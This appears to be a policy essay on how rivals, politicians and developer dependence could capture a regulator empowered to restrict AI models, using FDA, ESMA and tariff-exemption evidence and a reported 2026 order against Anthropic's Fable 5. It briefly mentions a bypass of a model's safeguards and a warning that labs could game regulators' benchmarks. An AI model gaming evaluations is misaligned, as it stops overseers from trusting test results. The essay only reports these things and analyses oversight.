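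AI companies and investors also spend on elections to influence the rules, but they disagree about how strict the rules should be. Leading the Future, a political group funded partly by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favor light regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

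Drug regulators have faced similar pressures for longer. Companies' fees cover nearly half of the FDA's budget, and some of its reviewers later work for the companies they reviewed. In 2016 Bien and Prasad traced 55 reviewers of cancer and blood drugs and found that 15 of the 26 who had left the agency went on to work for or advise the industry. The prospect of such work gives reviewers a reason to please companies, but the finding is not evidence that any of them did. In 2002 Congress's auditors checked whether the fees had affected safety. The share of drugs withdrawn for safety reasons was 3.10% in the eight years before the fees began and 3.47% in the eight years after. The difference was small and varied with the years compared.

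A European country that hosts many contract-for-difference (CFD) firms has jobs and tax revenue to protect. National regulators, including those of Cyprus and Malta, are the voting members of ESMA's board (ESMA, *Summary of Conclusions*, 2018). The EU Ombudsman visited ESMA in connection with investors' complaints about certain Cyprus-based firms (ESMA board minutes, 2017). The board still adopted strict limits on CFDs. The minutes of its meeting the next day record no dispute about them, although any argument would probably have come earlier.

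Resistance was easier to see after the European limits ended, when Poland, home to a large CFD firm, let experienced retail customers use leverage of up to 100:1 despite ESMA's objections. That might have been regulatory capture or honest disagreement about what those customers needed. Either way, a board of 28 national regulators was harder for one country's industry to influence than that country's own regulator. Most frontier developers are American, so an American AI regulator would be in a similar position to Poland's.

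An AI regulator would also depend on developers for expertise and access to their models. Anthropic has promised staff and computing power for joint research, which is useful, but a regulator that relies on such help may hesitate to offend the company. A developer could also soften enforcement by becoming less helpful, and the Atlantic Council author worries that companies will share less if their disclosures can trigger an order. Siméon Campos, the founder of an AI startup, warns in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that labs could "game" the benchmarks that regulators use.

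A legal right of access would reduce this dependence, and so would publicly employed testers. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that California's new safety proposals include independent monitors inside labs. The monitors would also need safeguards against conflicts of interest, since a monitor who hopes to work for the lab later has the same conflict as a drug reviewer who hopes to work for a drug company.

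### Rivals that prompt an order

A ban on one model sends its customers elsewhere, so a competitor can gain from it without improving its own product. Competitors have the most influence at the trigger stage, because they have the skill to find weaknesses and can choose which ones to report. They may also press for a definition that covers a rival's model but not their own.

The best evidence comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which later handled the Fable 5 controls. In 2018 it began handling importers' requests for exemptions from new steel and aluminum tariffs. American producers could object to these requests. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Certain Communications by Department Officials Suggest Improper Influence* (2019) reported that the bureau had changed a screening criterion within days of hearing from an objector. The change was likely to make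 it reject more requests. The auditors found no evidence that importers knew about the objector's message or had a chance to reply.

The auditors also examined more than 100 meetings and phone calls between officials and interested parties over 13 months, none of which had an official record of what was discussed. Officials had reconsidered several approved exemptions at an objector's request, though the auditors had no evidence that officials reversed any. These findings show an opportunity for improper influence and the appearance of it, but not how many decisions it changed. The final audit, *Decisions on Exclusions from Section 232 Tariffs Were Not Transparent*, also found that the department had refused some requests based on incomplete and contradictory information.

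A company's report about a competitor's model can be true even if the company would gain from a restriction. Competitors are among the few organizations able to test a frontier model thoroughly, so a regulator that ignored them would lose some of its best evidence. The regulator needs to repeat their tests, both on the model they complained about and on others.

### Politicians that reward and punish

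A politician can gain by imposing an order on a critic or by deciding who escapes it. Granting an exemption or lifting an order early is especially easy to misuse because each decision affects one company and attracts little attention.

Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, measured this in a separate program of exemptions from tariffs on Chinese goods. The US Trade Representative's office approved 14.6% of the 7,015 requests they studied. They compared these decisions with each company's donations in the 2016 election cycle. That was at least two years before the tariffs, so companies were unlikely to have donated to win an exemption.

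| One standard deviation more spending on | Change in the chance of approval |
|---|---|
| Donations to Republicans, who held the presidency | +3.94 percentage points |
| Donations to Democrats | −3.40 percentage points |
| Lobbying | +2.15 percentage points |

SupplyChainBrain reports that the approval rate was 18.5% for significant Republican donors and 11.2% for companies that gave mainly to Democrats. An approval added about $51 million to the median company's market value.

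Donors to the other party did worse, which is hard to explain if lobbying works by giving officials useful information. The favoritism was only partial, because requests that met the official criteria also did better. The study covers one administration and leaves out donations to super PACs, which can raise unlimited sums.

Other evidence suggests less capture. Fotak and colleagues cite earlier studies in which lobbying had little or no effect on trade policy, and they found no link between donations and approvals in the steel and aluminum program. An inspector general oversaw that program, whereas the program for Chinese goods had no effective outside oversight. The two programs also differed in other ways, so the comparison cannot prove that oversight explains the different results. It does suggest that capture takes different forms, since the steel program appears to have been free of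 partisan favoritism but open to pressure from objectors.

The restriction on Mythos 5 came to resemble a tariff with exemptions, and the Commerce Department published no criteria for its list of approved organizations. There is no evidence that donations affected the list, but if they had, outsiders would have found it very hard to tell.

### The interests around the Fable 5 order

The order of 12 June 2026 involved an informant with a large financial interest, officials already in conflict with the developer, and private negotiations. Each is a reason for suspicion, but the known facts support some suspicions better than others.

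| Who | What journalists and analysts have reported | What remains an inference | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, and told Anthropic about the bypass before its chief executive told the Treasury secretary | It wanted to damage or discipline Anthropic | Herrera and Nolan |
| Other companies | At least five contacted officials before the order | They were rivals seeking an advantage | Axios |
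| Officials | They had blacklisted Anthropic, and Sacks had accused it of "fear-mongering" | The order was a further punishment | Herrera and Nolan |
| Both sides in the talks | They settled the terms in private | Officials used the order to extract unrelated concessions | Atlantic Council |

Simple rivalry is a poor explanation for Amazon's conduct. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* points out that Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and supplies the chips that train and run its models. A shutdown therefore hurt Amazon too. Andy Jassy, its chief executive, reportedly raised the bypass during a call arranged for another purpose, and officials encouraged him to take it to the Treasury secretary. He also told the secretary he was worried about the cyber abilities of every leading lab's models. These details come from people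 familiar with Amazon, so they may flatter the company. S&P Global reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the bureau's head, declined to confirm or deny Jassy's role when a member of Congress asked.

Less is known about the other companies. Without their names, nobody outside the government can judge whether they were worried customers or competitors.

The case that the order was political punishment is stronger but incomplete. A federal judge later found that the earlier blacklisting was retaliation, and officials reportedly had no plans to extend the June controls to other labs. But The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026) reported that the conflict had been showing signs of easing. An administration official also told Axios that Anthropic was treated differently because no other model had reached the level set by Mythos. Two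 weeks later, officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. It is plausible that the bypass prompted the order and that the earlier conflict made officials less willing to accept Anthropic's assurances.

The official explanation does little to settle the matter. In his letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). That risk differs from the danger of a bypass that any user might try.

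Anthropic negotiated under unusual pressure because it had filed to sell shares to the public. Officials kept the bargaining power the order gave them even after Lutnick lifted the controls. When he lifted them, he cited Anthropic's agreement to cooperate on safety protocols for future models as well as the two he had restricted. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that he also said the department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

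It extended to other companies too. Kessler told Congress that developers now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary testing program.

### Would the power protect the leading labs?

Sacks argues that Anthropic uses fear of AI to win rules that only Anthropic can easily meet, shutting out startups and open-source developers. He calls the proposed regulator "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that license drivers, and predicts long queues for approval while China moves ahead (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that certification would require, which is a practical reason to take the charge seriously.

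The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, expects that any agency that decides which models are safe will use that power to punish companies the government dislikes. It thinks the temptation is especially strong for a product that can produce political or artistic content.

Amodei replies that the effect depends on the rules. He says Anthropic tries to propose ones that slow the leading companies and help smaller competitors, often by exempting developers with low revenue or low training costs. Kahn says more broadly that large restaurant chains probably find food-safety rules easier to follow than small ones do, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison is only partly convincing. Training a frontier model costs far more than opening a restaurant, so few companies compete, and a rule that removes even one of them matters more.

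Like Sacks, Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, sees a danger of capture, but he concludes that the government should regulate AI without leaving the design of the rules to Anthropic and OpenAI. That seems right, since a company's interest in a rule is a reason to examine it closely but not to reject regulation altogether.

The charge that regulation entrenches incumbents applies more to licensing than to temporary intervention, because a regulator using temporary powers contacts a startup only if its model appears dangerous. The first major American order also targeted a market leader, which gave its competitors an opportunity.

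An intervention power could favor large companies. A small developer may not be able to afford the tests needed to get an order lifted, so the government should pay for them if the developer's revenue is below a set threshold. Open-weight models are harder to accommodate, because a condition that a hosted service can meet, such as having a working classifier, may amount to a ban on an open model. The law should allow a condition with that effect only where the regulator has found a danger serious enough to justify stopping publication.

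*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rather rely on product liability, which makes companies pay for the harm their products cause. Politicians would find this harder to misuse, because courts decide the cases. But companies pay only after the harm is done, and only if the victim can trace it to a particular model. The EU is adopting both approaches. Its stricter liability rules begin on 9 December 2026, four months after the European Commission gained its enforcement powers over AI models.

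Cato's criticism of the June order also supports a written law. Cato considers the informal American process worse in some ways than formal licensing, because companies cannot see the standard or appeal decisions, and it wants Congress to set clear limits. Some investors also support clear regulation, including Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. He told Axios that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target".

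### Do short terms help or hurt?

If an order has a short term, the regulator has to defend it in public more often, but lobbyists also get more deadlines to work towards, as Kysar argues about sunset clauses.

Suppose that a ban on a competitor's model is worth G a week to a rival. Lobbying costs F and raises the chance of a T-week renewal by q. It is then worthwhile if:

q × G × T > F

With G = $10 million, q = 5% and F = $3 million, the rival could expect to gain $6.5 million from lobbying for a 13-week renewal but only $2 million from lobbying for a four-week one, so it would lobby only for the longer renewal. Short terms therefore discourage some lobbying. But a company that already has lobbyists in Washington might spend only $1 million on each attempt, and would then lobby at every four-week renewal, or 13 times a year. Very short terms may thus favor companies with permanent lobbying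 operations over smaller ones.

A politician who wants concessions gains most from an order with no end date. If a developer is losing $50 million a week and knows the order will lapse in two weeks, it should offer concessions worth no more than $100 million to end the order today. That limit disappears if officials can renew the order whenever they like. The Atlantic Council author argues that a 30-day expiry would have kept the Fable 5 order from becoming an "open-ended bargaining chip", but this is true only if each renewal requires new evidence, as the author also proposes. Officials should also need new evidence to reimpose an order they have lifted.

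ESMA changed little across its six renewal decisions on binary options and CFDs, despite industry objections, which is somewhat reassuring. Short terms are probably safe from this kind of bargaining when the regulator renews on published evidence, but risky when it renews after private talks.

### Testing the remedies

Publishing decisions is necessary but not enough to prevent favoritism. The Trade Representative's office posted its decision letters on tariff exemptions, yet donors to the ruling party still did better at winning them. Investors seem to have anticipated this, because share prices rose less when a politically connected company won an exemption. An AI regulator should therefore publish a finding that others can check, including the tests it ran, the results and the level that justified the order. It can withhold the prompts if they would help attackers.

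Separating testing from enforcement, as the Atlantic Council paper proposes, would make it harder to invent a danger. But the testing center and the export-control bureau both belong to the Commerce Department, so a secretary who wanted a particular answer could pressure both. The testing center's director would need a fixed term and the right to publish findings without the secretary's approval. An inspector general should also review a sample of orders and exemptions.

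A rule of equal treatment would be the best safeguard against misuse of the power by rivals and politicians. After issuing an order, the regulator would have perhaps a week to run the same tests on comparable models. It would then have to restrict every model that failed, lift the order, or explain why it treated the models differently. Under this rule, officials would have needed evidence that Fable 5 was more dangerous than the eight models that matched it in Anthropic's comparison. They might have been able to provide it. The rule would also discourage a company from reporting a weakness in a rival's model that its own models share.

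Informants should have to disclose their interests to the regulator, including investments, supply contracts and competing products. Under the policy in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Section 232 Ex Parte Communications*, the bureau publishes a summary of any private communication about a tariff exemption request and does not consider its contents. An AI regulator could not ignore a private warning about an urgent danger, but it could record the warning, give the developer the technical details at once, and publish the informant's name and interests within a few weeks. Employees who report their own company should be able to remain anonymous.

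Under a bureau proposal described in International Trade Today's *BIS proposes changes to Section 232 exclusion process* (2023), a producer objecting to an exemption would also have had to certify that it was willing and able to supply the product itself. Similarly, a company that reports a dangerous model could have to certify that it has tried the same technique on its own model.

Finally, the law should limit what a regulator can accept in return for lifting an order. Each condition should address the danger identified in the published finding, and the regulator should publish the agreement and offer the same terms to any developer with the same problem. A requirement to install a better classifier would clearly qualify. Early access to future models might be sensible policy, but the government should require it of every leading developer through a general rule, not obtain it from one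 company whose product it has taken offline.
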